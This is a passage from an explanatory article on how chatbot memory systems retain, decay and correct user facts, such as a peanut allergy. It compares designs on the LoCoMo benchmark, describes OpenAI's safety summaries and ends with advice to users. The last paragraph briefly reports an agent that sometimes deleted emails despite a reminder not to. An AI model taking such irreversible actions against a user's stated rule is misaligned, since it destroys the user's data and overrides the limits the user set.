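A system can also assume that most facts lose their relevance. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, store short facts in a main memory and give each one a weight that starts at 1 and falls until the software retrieves the fact again:

weight = exp(−r × t), where r = r₀ × exp(−0.15 × k)

Here t is the number of turns since the last retrieval and k is the number of retrievals so far. Each retrieval resets the weight to 1 and slows later decay. The starting rate r₀ depends on the kind of fact. When the weight falls below 0.1, which takes about 2.3/r turns, the software moves the fact to an archive.

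| Kind of fact | r₀ | Turns in the main memory if never retrieved | Turns after ten retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing state | 0.69 | 3 | 15 |
| Current context | 0.05 | 46 | 206 |
| Core fact about the user | 0 | No limit | No limit |

If the system labels the peanut allergy as current context, the allergy leaves the main memory at about turn 48, twelve turns before the user asks for the menu. If the system labels it as a core fact, it stays forever. Edogun and colleagues call this exemption "a policy decision rather than a measurement", because they think a fact about who the user is shouldn't expire just because nobody has mentioned it. But a core fact that the user got wrong won't expire either, so the system still needs a way to correct it.

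The fading has little effect on what the model receives. The software searches both the main memory and the archive for every question, because the researchers found no benefit in leaving the archive out. When they used the weights to rank the search results, the share of questions for which the search found the answer fell by 5.3 points. Their comparison with plain search therefore mostly tests the effect of storing short facts instead of the original text.

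The two-tier memory and plain search answered the same 1,985 questions from the LoCoMo test, using the same model. On the four kinds of question that most researchers use, the memory scored 71.4% and plain search 64.6%, and the memory used a third less text. Most of the lead came from questions about dates, where the memory scored 71.7% and plain search 46.1%. The memory works out dates as it stores facts, whereas plain search often returned phrases such as "next month" without identifying the month.

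With LoCoMo's fifth kind of question included, the two-tier memory's lead over plain search shrank to two points (63.4% against 61.4%), which could be chance. LoCoMo's creators wrote these "adversarial" questions as traps that a model should recognize as unanswerable, but Edogun and colleagues treat them as ordinary questions with wordy answers. Several of the published examples seem to attribute one speaker's experiences to the other. When one asked about a family camping trip, the two-tier memory replied that Caroline hadn't gone camping with her family, and the judge marked this wrong. Plain search may therefore have earned points for confusing the two speakers, so the result on the other four kinds of question is a better guide.

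### "It was my son, not me"

Suppose at turn 30 the user writes, "Actually, it was my son who had the reaction, not me." The peanuts in satay are still dangerous if the son is coming to dinner on Saturday. The software should replace "the user is allergic to peanuts" with "the user's son is allergic to peanuts". A careful chatbot would ask who is coming, or leave peanuts out and explain why.

None of these studies tested such a correction, but the designs suggest what would probably happen.

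| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | The model receives both remarks and has to connect them |
| List from a small model | "No peanuts", if it is on the list, stays there with no mention of the son |
| Separate store of instructions | Both remarks count as ordinary conversation, and the search may return one without the other |
| Copying earlier turns | The model gets it right if it copies both remarks, but copying only turn 2 brings back the mistake |
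| Two-tier memory | The software marks the old fact as invalid and adds one about the son, if it works out what "it" means |

The correction is hard to process because it contains neither "peanut" nor "allergic". The small model that compiles the list receives the new message, the chatbot's latest reply and the existing list, but its instructions are to use the list only to avoid duplicates. If the latest reply was about a birthday cake, the small model has little information about which fact the user is correcting.

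The two-tier memory has the most suitable structure, since it attaches each fact to a person or thing and keeps replaced facts on record as invalid. However, 38.8% of the 11,902 links it created between people and things in LoCoMo pointed to a name it had never stored, usually because the wording differed slightly. The researchers added a step that matches similar names, but it may not connect "my son" with "Tom", since the two have no words in common.

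### What OpenAI carries forward for safety

ChatGPT also keeps "safety summaries," which OpenAI describes as short, factual notes about earlier remarks that could matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They are meant for cases in which a user shows subtle signs of distress or harmful intent in one conversation, then makes a request in a later one that would look harmless on its own.

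This is a form of pinning in which the software keeps a brief note instead of the whole conversation. OpenAI describes these summaries as covering distress and harmful intent, so users can't count on them to carry a food allergy into the next conversation.

The notes could become outdated like any other pinned fact, for instance after a user recovers from a crisis. According to an OpenAI help page, turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting does not stop it from using earlier context for limited safety purposes, which are separate from the personalization controls.

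### What a user can do

The most effective step is to repeat the fact in the request that depends on it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models almost always followed a rule placed right before the request but often failed to follow one at the start of a long transcript. A user asking for a Thai dinner menu, for example, can add "no peanuts" to the request. A user who can't remember everything they have said can ask the chatbot to consider their earlier preferences. This reminder worked very well for Claude 3 Sonnet after ten turns but much less well after 300.

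If a fact should apply to the rest of the conversation, it helps to phrase it as a rule and call it important. With Anthropic's standard summary prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly stated rules in its summaries of tool-use transcripts and 22% of those introduced as important constraints. Most rules still disappeared, so it also helps to restate the rule if the software displays a notice that it has compacted the conversation. When a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with a recap of the facts usually works better than correcting the model again.

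When a fact changes, the user should state the new version in full, as in "My son is allergic to peanuts, and I'm not", so that a small model that reads only this message can record it correctly. The user should also check the chatbot's saved memories for the old version, which can override the correction. ChatGPT's memory controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns Memory back on.

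A reminder is not enough protection against an action the user can't undo. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails even after a reminder, and it could do so without separate approval. If the agent has permission to read emails but not delete them, the emails are safe even if it forgets the rule.
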